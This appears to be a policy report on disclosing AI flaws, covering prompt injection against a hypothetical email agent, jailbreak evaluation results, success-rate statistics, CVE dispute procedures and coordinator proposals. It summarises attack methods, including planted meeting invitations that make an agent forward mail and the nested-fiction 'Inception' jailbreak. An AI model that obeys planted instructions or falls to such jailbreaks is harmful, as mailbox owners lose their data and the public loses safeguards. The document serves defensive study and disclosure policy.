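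Vendors also put filters around the model, but these make mistakes too. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless cybersecurity requests that it blocks in order to catch more of the harmful ones. An email filter strict enough to stop every planted instruction would presumably also stop a colleague's invitation that asks everyone to forward last month's figures. A stricter filter blocks more legitimate mail along with the attacks, so at some point the vendor will reasonably stop tightening it.

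Engineers can sometimes do better by limiting what the agent may do instead of changing the model. If the agent needs its owner's approval before it emails a new address, the planted text may still fool the model, but the messages stay in the mailbox. The vendor could fairly call the theft problem fixed, though a fooled agent might still delete appointments. Two analysts would disagree about whether the product was fixed if one checked whether the model obeys the invitation and the other checked whether mail leaves the account.

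Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones. When several companies' models share a flaw, each company mitigates it at its own speed and to its own standard. If the finder publishes when the first company says it has finished, customers of the slower companies will still be exposed.

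### How far have vendors got?

In autumn 2026, prompt injection could look nearly solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a public contest for human attackers succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

The Google DeepMind team then had AI agents write the attacks. In each of 100 scenarios, a model received a routine task along with planted text meant to make it use an unrelated tool, such as a health log when the task was to book a tutoring session. The attacking agents could make up to 320 attempts per scenario and saw the result of each one. The table shows how many scenarios each model withstood against the strongest attacker.

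| Model under attack | Survived 150 attempts | Survived every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1 | 1 |

When weaker Gemini models did the attacking, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. A vendor could therefore have truthfully reported either 100% or 66% for the same model. The team had switched off Google's defences outside the model and chosen mostly harmless goals, which the model may have been less likely to refuse than a goal such as stealing mail. A finished product should do better than the results in the table. Even so, Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved".

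Smaller tests had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences on a small open model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful attack that adjusted to the defence worked 41.8% of the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so a tester who stopped after 200 would have passed them.

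Defences outside the model look more promising. In the same evaluation, a filter on the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that another outside defence cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, although standard attacks on an agent using the messaging service Slack still worked 10.8% of the time. An adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%, but according to the paper, the attacker may simply have been weak.

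Jailbreaks have become harder too, but they are still possible. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that every system tested had been jailbroken. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in half a year, which Davies credits to engineering effort, not smarter models. According to CNAS, more than 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's defences in January 2026 produced no universal jailbreak. UK AISI developed a stronger automated method in February, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. They also broke Claude Fable 5 within hours in single-turn conversations. These results come from different models and tests, so they aren't directly comparable over time. Still, a vendor that closed a jailbreak report in January because of its test results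 would have had good reason to reopen it in March.

### When "fixed" is a measured rate

The email vendor's engineers cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 4%, but how much that helps depends on how many times an attacker can try. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 50 |
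|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Before the mitigation, an attacker who sent one invitation each to 10,000 strangers would get into about 4,000 mailboxes. Now the same attacker would get into about 400. But an attacker who wants one executive's mail and can send 50 invitations still has an 87% chance of success, down from near certainty. The mitigation therefore protects most customers from the first attacker but barely protects the executive from the second. To hold the second attacker to a 5% chance, the vendor would have to cut the success rate to about 0.1% per invitation.

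Real attempts are not independent, so the table may overstate or understate the risk. The 4% may come from one customer setup in 25 where the attack always works, in which case everyone else is safe however many invitations arrive. The vendor might also notice 50 strange invitations to the same person. But an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the table shows, as the DeepMind attackers did.

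Measuring how often an attack still works after a repair takes more effort than most triage teams put into a report. If the true rate is 4%, an analyst who replays the attack 25 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes. The analyst would need 74 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Four successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 10%, so a vendor with a 5% limit and a finder who disputes the repair could both cite that result.

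The choice of attack matters even more than the sample. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes protective prompts that cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1% over 100 trials. An adaptive attacker then needed at most 50 queries to find a variant that always got past the model's strongest single protective prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted 900 queries from a similar attacker. In later sessions, GPT-4.1-mini no longer carried out the original attack even without a protective prompt, for reasons the study could not identify. A vendor could have cited those sessions as proof of a repair even if it had done nothing.

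A verdict of "fixed" needs a date, a model version, a set of attacks, a number of attempts and a pass mark. It should also include how much legitimate mail the fix blocks, because an agent that ignores all invitations would get a perfect score. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's outputs include how often bad outputs appear for relevant prompts, which at least gives both sides a starting figure. The finder and the vendor should agree on the rest before the engineers begin, because afterwards each will know which test gives the result it wants.

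Most of these items are technical, and the vendor's own engineers can handle them well. But testing cannot settle the pass mark, meaning how often an attack may still succeed after the fix, because that depends on how much risk to customers is acceptable. Lowering the limit protects customers better but means the vendor must spend more and give up features. Project Zero avoids the question by publishing on a fixed date, whether or not the repair is finished, though a customer who reads about an attack that still works 4% of the time has to decide whether to keep using the agent.

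### Should anyone publish a flaw that nobody can repair?

A deadline works by giving the vendor a reason to fix the flaw sooner. If the vendor cannot finish the fix, the argument against publishing is strong, because publishing on day 90 gives attackers a working method without giving the engineers any new ideas.

But the usual reason for secrecy, giving the vendor time to repair the flaw, also no longer applies. The email vendor's mitigation stopped improving on day 21, so another 69 days of silence would not make it any better. Meanwhile, customers who knew about the remaining 4% could stop the agent from reading strangers' invitations, keep confidential mail out of the account, or switch to a rival that does better. For a flaw like this, it may make sense to publish when the mitigation stops improving, which could be well before a fixed deadline.

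CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar argument in an earlier report, *Securing AI*. It expected patches for machine-learning flaws to be slow, partial and expensive, and recommended that disclosures stress mitigations over patches and be written for users as well as vendors. Treating mitigation as an acceptable outcome might also bring out flaws that would otherwise go unreported. CSET also considered attacks on machine learning brittle, with high failure rates, and therefore more useful as warnings than as threats. That premise has held up badly, because a high failure rate offers little protection when an attacker can send 50 invitations for free.

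Others see less need for special treatment. Spring and three colleagues, two of the four from CERT/CC, concluded that the 2020 CVE rules could cover flaws in machine-learning algorithms. The catalogue already included CVE-2004-2761, a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5 that no patch could remove. An identifier is useful even without a patch, because US federal agencies usually understand "known vulnerabilities" to mean those with a CVE. But programmers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, while customers who give up one vulnerable agent can only move to a less vulnerable one. To choose between agents, they need comparable attack success rates, which a CVE record doesn't normally contain.

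The strongest advocates of ordinary disclosure norms for jailbreaks are Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They write that companies "can usually implement a fix" once they know about a jailbreak, and they want publication after a limited embargo. They quote Google's opposite view, that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and don't suit a disclosure programme. The two views are partly about different problems. A company can often block a reported jailbreak, and sometimes its close relatives, within weeks, but nobody knows how to remove a model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks. A deadline therefore makes sense for the reported attack but very little for the general problem. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in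 two of four leading models, which suggests that many would remain after any single repair.

How customers can use the information also depends on the type of flaw. The owner of a mailbox is the victim of a prompt injection and can take precautions. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the people at risk from a homemade weapon gain nothing by learning the exact prompt, though they do benefit if governments and buyers learn that the safeguard failed, how badly, and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential while letting researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay. In a post that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute takes a similar position on evaluations, combining maximum transparency with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details.

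Current contracts often go further than that. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons forbids participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's comparable programme puts prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. It isn't clear whether a participant may warn another company whose model is vulnerable to the same prompt. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has no such agreement. Researchers may tell other vendors, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing. Anthropic evidently considers these looser terms workable for at least one dangerous subject, though instructions for making a pathogen may call for more caution than a technique for finding software bugs.

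Publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores a jailbreak partly on how easily an attacker can find it, and a public technique gets the full score on that factor. Anthropic may also raise the rating if the attack exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch. This is a welcome reversal of the policies that Piao and colleagues found at two vendors, which excluded flaws because the vendors could not patch them directly. A rating can also fall when an analyst reassesses the jailbreak later, because the scale measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw is serious in December 2021 but gives an attacker no advantage today, when every scanner detects the flaw.

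Keeping the method secret also prevents the public from checking who is right about it. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to US officials in June 2026. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and supported only by "verbal evidence". The government called its source highly credible and barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew the model from everyone, but has since restored access. Publishing the prompt could have settled the dispute, but at an unacceptable risk. A private test by someone both sides trusted could have settled it with far less risk, and a disclosure deadline of any length cannot provide such a test.

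### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can release a safer version but cannot withdraw the old copies or add a filter to them. These open-weight models were also the most vulnerable in the evidence above. Davies found them 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models, and none of the three in the DeepMind test withstood 150 attempts in more than five scenarios.

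If a prompt injection flaw cannot be fully fixed, there is a stronger case for publishing it early. Only the businesses that run agents on the affected model can put defences around their own copies, and they can't do so while the finder waits for the developer. A short private warning to the large hosting companies would still be useful, because they can protect many customers at once.

The finder of a dangerous jailbreak may have to withhold the prompt indefinitely. If a prompt reliably produces instructions for a chemical weapon, it will work on downloaded copies of the model for as long as anyone keeps them, and an embargo of 30 or 90 days does not change that.

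Open weights make triage easier. A reviewer can download the exact model version named in the vulnerability report, run the attack 3,000 times and repeat the test years later, without asking the developer for anything.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has written rules for many of these situations. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (27 August 2026) divides its evaluators' findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

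Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious users must also be able to do concrete, near-term harm with it, and a specific and feasible technical fix must exist. The category covers traditional software holes and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may also warn other companies if the flaw could affect their systems.

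Most of the rest are behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation, deception and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists or the problem is scientifically unsolved, whether the developer is likely to act during an embargo, and whether secrecy would help the public. Transluce may publish without warning the developer if publicity would steer consumers to safer products and wouldn't help attackers much. This discretionary category is large. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), which appears to report the same survey as Piao and colleagues, found that most public AI incidents concern content safety, while vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities.

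Under the exceptions, Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. It may also withhold some attack strings to test later whether a repair works on more than the published examples, which is a sensible response to vendors that block only the reported wording. Developers that offer no safe harbour or repeatedly retaliate against researchers may lose their advance notice, which gives them a practical reason to publish a decent policy.

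The email agent's flaw is hard to categorise. The injection is reproducible and harmful, but it is unclear whether a mitigation that leaves a 4% success rate counts as a "specific technical fix". If it does, the 60-day rule applies. If not, the theft of customers' mail is a behavioural flaw, and Transluce may publish it immediately. The 60-day rule also covers universal jailbreaks, which suggests that a partial fix counts, since companies can block individual jailbreaks but not the whole class. Either way, Transluce decides. Because Transluce is the finder here, a vendor that insists the flaw is unfixable may hasten publication, whereas under the vendor's own bounty rules the same claim could get the report rejected.

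Evaluators sometimes have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access to a developer's systems. When bound by such an agreement, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy within the agreement's terms. Privileged access probably produces the best evidence about flaws that are hard to fix, so this exception could cover some of the most important cases.

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Requirement 5.4 of the standard obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. The AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so it is complying with a standard from a group it chairs. The requirement still has some value, because a developer can read in advance how an evaluator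 will treat a flaw, and outsiders can complain if the evaluator does something else.

Trust in the case-by-case decisions depends on the evaluator's independence, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers AEF-1 weak on that point. The standard tells evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, but its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are negotiating a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company and the answer on the checklist was still "No". An evaluator in that position could delay disclosing an embarrassing behavioural flaw for months without missing a deadline,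 because Transluce's policy sets none for behavioural flaws.

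## Who could judge reports independently, and how would escalation work?

An outside reviewer who could overrule a company that had wrongly rejected the report of the poisoned invitation would need to be independent, understand how language models fail, have access to the agent as it was when the finder tested it, and be able to act on the verdict, at least by publishing it. Several organisations meet two or three of these four requirements. Those most free to publish have only a customer's view of a hosted product, while those that can look inside it have accepted limits on what they publish.

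### The candidates

CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures for longer than anyone else. It now works with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Experts from both teams review AI reports that arrive through VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for handling cases with vendors.

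Many countries also have a national computer security incident response team, and some of these teams can assign CVEs. Luxembourg's team, CIRCL (2026), announced on 20 May that it was becoming a CNA under the Root run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Two programmes that could judge reports independently pay finders themselves. The security company Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative, which has to judge a flaw before buying it, so it reaches a verdict before the vendor does. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, 0DIN accepts reports about any company's system and can share or publish them. Ordinary bounty platforms such as HackerOne work for the vendor.

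The newest candidates are evaluators who work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

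| Candidate | Independence from the vendor | Experience with AI flaws | View of a hosted product | If the vendor disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC and AISIRT | High; the US government sponsors CERT/CC's notes | A dedicated team and several published cases | A customer's view, plus whatever the vendor shares | Can publish anyway |
| National teams such as CIRCL | High; governments usually pay | Varies by country | The same as CERT/CC's | Can publish, and some can assign CVEs |
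| Zero Day Initiative | High, but its owner sells protection against flaws | Mostly conventional software | A customer's view | Publishes after its deadline |
| Bounty platforms | Low; the vendor is the client | Mixed | Whatever the client allows | Can mediate |
| 0DIN | High | Specialises in generative AI | A customer's view | Has a route to publication |
| Embedded evaluators | Partial; the company grants the access | Strong on model behaviour | Internal systems, within an agreed scope | Can publish, subject to redactions |

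Bounty platforms are the weakest candidates for hearing an appeal. Munro (2026), in *AI noise and the effect it’s having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, complains that the platforms' junior analysts do not always recognise how severe a flaw is, which makes it harder to get the report to the company. Munro is describing his experience as a finder, so his account gives only one side. He proposes that platforms filter out trivial reports and that finders with serious ones get a direct line to the company. That would correct some of the platforms' mistakes, but the company would still make the final decision.

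The Zero Day Initiative has the opposite bias. Its owner, Trend Micro, has customers who pay for protection, which gives it a commercial reason to consider flaws serious. The Initiative also chooses which reports to buy, and would probably have little interest in a jailbreak or a disputed design choice.

Embedded evaluators could solve the hardest practical problem, because they may be able to see the old version of a model or the logs of what it did. But their job is to assess the company's models and safety work, and the agreed scope would probably have to change for them to hear appeals from outside finders. They also depend on the company for access and may be hoping to work there, as in the case Bak-Coleman cites. They would make better expert witnesses than judges. A coordinator could ask them a narrow factual question, such as how often the April version of the agent forwarded mail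 in fifty attempts, and then decide for itself whether that was a vulnerability.

### How CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a case in which a coordinator dealt with several AI companies at once. Two finders each reported a jailbreak that worked on many chatbots with almost no change in wording. In the first, called "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, in which the safeguards do not apply. In the second, the user asks the model how it should *not* answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions.

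CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, 50 days before it published its note on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on 8 April, 17 days before. The note also names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified.

After three weeks, DeepSeek replied that the reported problem was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and that the internal settings its model had seemed to reveal were invented. CERT/CC printed the full reply in its note and recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note's description lists DeepSeek among the affected services. CERT/CC recorded the other six companies as "Unknown" and said it had received no statement from them.

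CERT/CC could publish without anyone's consent, which most finders can't safely do. It also told seven companies about the same weakness, something no single vendor would have done. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, told Carnegie Mellon University that finders tend to report a problem in one system without looking for it in others. She thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them.

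But the note has little detail for a verdict. It contains no model versions, success rates or description of any test that CERT/CC ran. It reports that various vendors made statements and changed their services, but a reader cannot tell which ones did so or how well the changes worked. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but added that their presence in so many products raised the risk. That judgement is sensible, but it would hardly help a customer choose between chatbots.

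The silence of six large companies is harder to interpret. Some may have fixed the problem without replying, and OpenAI had supplied a statement for an earlier jailbreak note by the same CERT/CC writer, Cullen. It thanked the finder and said it was working to make its models more robust. Still, the 2025 case shows that vendors may not reply even when a coordinator contacts them, so an escalation rule has to specify what happens next.

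CERT/CC did not need a CVE to warn the public, and its note contains none. In 2019 it had also published a note about a way to get malicious files past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus. Cattell and colleagues point out that this flaw got no CVE, while a flaw in another company's email filter, which let outsiders build a copy of its model, did get one.

### What a finder can do when the vendor refuses a CVE

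The CVE system gives finders a formal way to overrule a vendor, but only about an entry in its catalogue. AI companies increasingly make the first decision about these entries, as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). OpenAI and Anthropic are CNAs, and Google and Microsoft were CNAs long before they sold chatbots. In April 2026, a CISA official urged AI companies to take a bigger part in the system, and an ENISA official named Anthropic as a potential CNA, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Anthropic became one in July.

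Membership gives a company duties, but also a right of first refusal over identifiers for flaws in its products. Anthropic had no such right when Guan published his attack in April. A finder with the same attack today would have to ask Anthropic first for an identifier. Under the CVE Program's current rules and MITRE's procedures, what the finder can do next depends on Anthropic's answer and on whether the flaw is already public.

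| Situation | The finder's next step |
|---|---|
| The vendor is not a CNA and will not request an identifier | Ask MITRE's CNA of Last Resort |
| The vendor agrees that a secret flaw is a vulnerability but won't assign a CVE | Ask a CNA of last resort, or assign one directly if the finder is a CNA with suitable scope |
| The vendor denies that a secret flaw is a vulnerability | Open a dispute |
| The flaw is public and the vendor refuses or stays silent for 72 hours | Alert the Root, which must decide for itself |

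Under the 2022 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a dispute can pass through four levels: the CNA, its Root, a Top-Level Root such as MITRE or CISA, and finally the Council of Roots. The Council chooses its cases, and if it declines one, the decision below stands without further appeal. Each level has three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide it, though it can ask for more time. This version is in a collection with the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), but VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates a second version to 2 July 2025, so the time limits may have changed.

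At eight business days per level, a confidential dispute that went through every level would take 32 business days, or a little over six weeks. For a public flaw, the vendor and the Root each have 72 hours, for a total of six days. A finder who wants an identifier quickly therefore does better to publish before disputing the vendor's decision. This is an odd incentive in a system meant to support orderly disclosure, and it will matter more as deadlines shorten. A finder who adopted Project Zero's planned 30-day limit would publish before a full dispute could finish. The CVE Program could remove the incentive by having Roots decide confidential disputes as quickly as public ones.

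Some of the substantive rules favour finders. If a vendor decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule that they should accept a vendor's denial. CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, and may treat a flaw that remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. If an email agent still obeys one invitation in 25 after a fix, the remaining flaw could therefore qualify as a new vulnerability.

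The flaw could also qualify for a CVE identifier even though the affected product runs on the vendor's servers. The CVE Program tells CNAs to assign an identifier and publish a record when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. Customers whose mail may have been stolen meet that second condition. A record can identify the affected product by date instead of version number, which suits a service that changes without notice. Chatbot jailbreaks are less certain to qualify, because the finder first has to show that the model's refusal is part of a security policy.

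The rules also help with the MCP dispute. If many products are vulnerable because they use the same specification, and a secure way to use it exists, each vulnerable product must get its own CVE. If no secure way exists, the specification gets a single CVE. Applications that run only fixed commands use MCP's local mode safely, so the rules support Hirschberg's view that the identifiers belonged to the downstream products. OX Security could have replied that CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. But in August 2026 the CVE Program added an exception, absent from the 2025 rules, that CNAs may make for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. The change makes it easier for a vendor to answer a report by documenting the danger, though the vendor would still have to show that users generally know about it.

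Finders do sometimes win disputes with vendors. In one case in the minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, a vendor CNA and a researcher disagreed about whether a flaw was a vulnerability. A second CNA took the dispute to MITRE on the researcher's behalf, MITRE put the two CNAs in touch, and the second CNA eventually published the record. A finder is in a much stronger position with the support of such an organisation, which is one reason to welcome CNAs like CIRCL that do not sell the products in question.

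Vendors can have good reasons to resist. A maintainer of the widely used data-transfer project curl, posting as bagder, described a dispute that had reached MITRE because a finder insisted on a CVE for a flaw the project did not consider serious enough in the circumstances. A commenter replied that everyone wants a CVE to list on their CV.

When a disagreement persists, the record can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The tag can be temporary or permanent, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, from the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. Such tags are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 120 disputed records among the 40,480 with a 2025 label, or about 0.3%. Another 18 had been disputed and then withdrawn. Among records with a 2024 label, 105 were disputed and another 82 had been disputed and then withdrawn, so disputes over that group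 were much more likely to end in withdrawal.

These figures leave out successful refusals, which produced no record. The author, who sits on the CVE Board, also suggests the process may be so tedious that few people bother with it.

CVE Board members have debated whether a group with several perspectives should make final rulings on permanently disputed records or whether readers are better off seeing both sides, according to another set of the board's minutes. For AI products, the answer probably depends on what is disputed. Showing both sides works well when everyone agrees on what the agent did but not on whether it should have done it. If the dispute is about whether the attack worked at all, customers can't tell from two opposing statements which is right, so somebody needs to run a test.

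### Judging a vendor by its own promises

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's proposed panel would compare a model's behaviour with what the vendor had said the model was for, whereas the CVE system applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

The vendor would first publish a card for the whole system, including any filters around the model. The card would state the system's intent, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, meaning its limits and known problems. A finder would then submit sample inputs and the outputs that the system should not have produced. The vendor would check whether the samples supported the report and whether the behaviour broke the promises on the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to the panel.

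Cattell and colleagues also suggest that if a vendor rejects a report on statistical grounds, the panel could ask for the vendor's data and examine it in confidence. If the email company claimed that its agent obeyed planted text once in 10,000 invitations and that the finder had picked the one bad case, the panel could check that claim without giving the finder the company's logs. After a report was accepted, software would rerun its samples periodically, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next.

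The obvious weakness is that the vendor writes the card. Suppose the vendor promises there that the agent acts only on its owner's instructions. The poisoned invitation breaks that promise, but the vendor might then revise the card to list planted instructions as a known limitation, and the next finder would lose. The proposal expressly uses scope to exclude known problems that the vendor has no intention or ability to fix within a year. One of its sample statements puts prompt injection out of scope for a model with no protections.

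Two other provisions limit the damage. A "common use" clause would make flaws in a particular use of a product reportable once enough customers used it that way, even if the vendor had never endorsed that use. The proposal does not set the threshold. The panel could also recommend publishing a flaw that was out of scope but potentially harmful. An honest exclusion would also help by itself, because few businesses would buy an email agent if the vendor admitted on its card that strangers could give it orders.

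The proposal is vaguer about who would sit on the panel. It suggests using the expert panels that AI audits may need anyway. Vendors and finders are expected to settle most cases themselves, as they do with ordinary CVEs, but that may be optimistic because AI disputes depend on intent more often. A trial was planned for the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, with independent experts settling disputes between participants and vendors.

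### Sending one report to everyone

Other proposals leave the judging to existing bodies and try to get reports to them sooner. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone a flaw might affect. The shared infrastructure would work as a coordination centre for AI flaws. McIlvenny and Google's Mark Jaycox were among the paper's 34 authors, so the idea had some support among both coordinators and vendors.

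FLARE-AI, the reporting tool whose designers ran the survey of reporting forms, puts part of this into practice. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but finders can fill in up to 30.

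The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the product named. The finder can just download the report, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. One option is to submit it through VINCE, where CERT/CC and AISIRT decide whether to arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Longpre and colleagues developed the tool with feedback from 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

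FLARE-AI does no triage. It doesn't check whether an attack works, keeps no reports on its own servers by default and cannot publish anything. It can still help independent triage if the finder sends the report to CERT/CC on the same day as to the vendor. CERT/CC then holds a dated copy outside the company, and the vendor can't plausibly deny having received the report. CERT/CC could also try the attack before the vendor changes the system.

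However, sending a coordinator an early copy of a report may break the vendor's confidentiality terms, such as Anthropic's. A finder who sent CERT/CC a copy on the first day could lose the bounty and perhaps the promise of legal protection. Unless vendors make an exception for recognised coordinators, the finders with the most to lose will keep reporting to one company at a time.

### An escalation path with dates

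When Anthropic reports a vulnerability in someone else's software and hears nothing for 15 days, it aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator. It still publishes when the disclosure deadline expires. An AI company could offer the same terms to people who report flaws in its own products.

This rule applies when a maintainer does not reply, but not when the maintainer rejects the report, because replying on the second day that the behaviour is intended counts as a response. The policy covers disagreements about severity, but it has no step for a maintainer who denies that there is a flaw. OpenAI allows itself more discretion and may share a finding, without the vendor's consent, with third parties that analyse vulnerabilities, but it sets no date for doing so.

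Applied to AI companies, a rule about silence would have missed the best-known disputes, because the companies did answer Guan and OX Security.

Silence from a vendor is much easier to deal with than a rejection. Anyone can confirm it by checking the dates, and the coordinator's first job is to find someone at the company who will read the report. After a rejection, the coordinator has to weigh the vendor's reasons, which takes expertise and often access. A norm that covers both cases therefore needs two tracks. The table below applies them to the poisoned invitation, assuming the vendor on the second track rejects the report on day 10.

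| Day | The vendor says nothing | The vendor rejects the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder reports the attack, with dates, settings and the number of successes and attempts | The same |
| 10 | The finder tries a second contact | The vendor rejects the report and gives reasons |
| 12 | | The finder appeals to the vendor, which must now preserve the tested version and its logs |
| 15 | A coordinator takes the case | |
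| 24 | | The vendor confirms the rejection, and a coordinator takes the case |
| 30 | The finder or coordinator publishes | |
| 38 | | The coordinator sends both sides its opinion |
| 45 | | The finder or coordinator publishes, with the opinion and the vendor's reply |

Most of these intervals have precedents in existing policies. The 15, 30 and 45 days come from Anthropic's policy, although there the choice between 30 and 45 depends on severity. The vendor's 12 days to reconsider are roughly equal to the eight business days in the 2022 CVE dispute policy. The coordinator's 14 days match the extension that Anthropic may give a maintainer who is making progress. If the vendor is a CNA and still refuses to assign an identifier after publication, the Root would decide within about six days, by day 36 or day 51.

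A vendor that rejects a report gets 15 more days than one that doesn't respond. That seems fair, because a rejection gives reasons somebody can examine, and the extra time discourages vendors from ignoring reports. If the coordinator agrees with the vendor, publishing the report does little harm, and the finder may decide against it.

A vendor could try to get around the first track by sending an automatic receipt, or a message every two weeks saying that it is still investigating. The CVE Program addresses a similar problem by requiring its CNAs to answer administrative messages in a timely manner and not counting automated responses. For triage, the clock should stop only when the vendor accepts or rejects the report, or asks a specific question that the finder can answer. The vendor could get one extension, with a stated reason, to allow for attacks that take weeks to reproduce.

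Quick rejections are just as easy to automate. Anthropic's bounty policy allows it to close false-positive or theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable", and requires a working demonstration with every submission. Escalation should also require a demonstration, so that coordinators don't have to test attacks that finders cannot show working. For a flaw that appears only some of the time, such as in three attempts out of ten, a recorded series of attempts should count as a demonstration.

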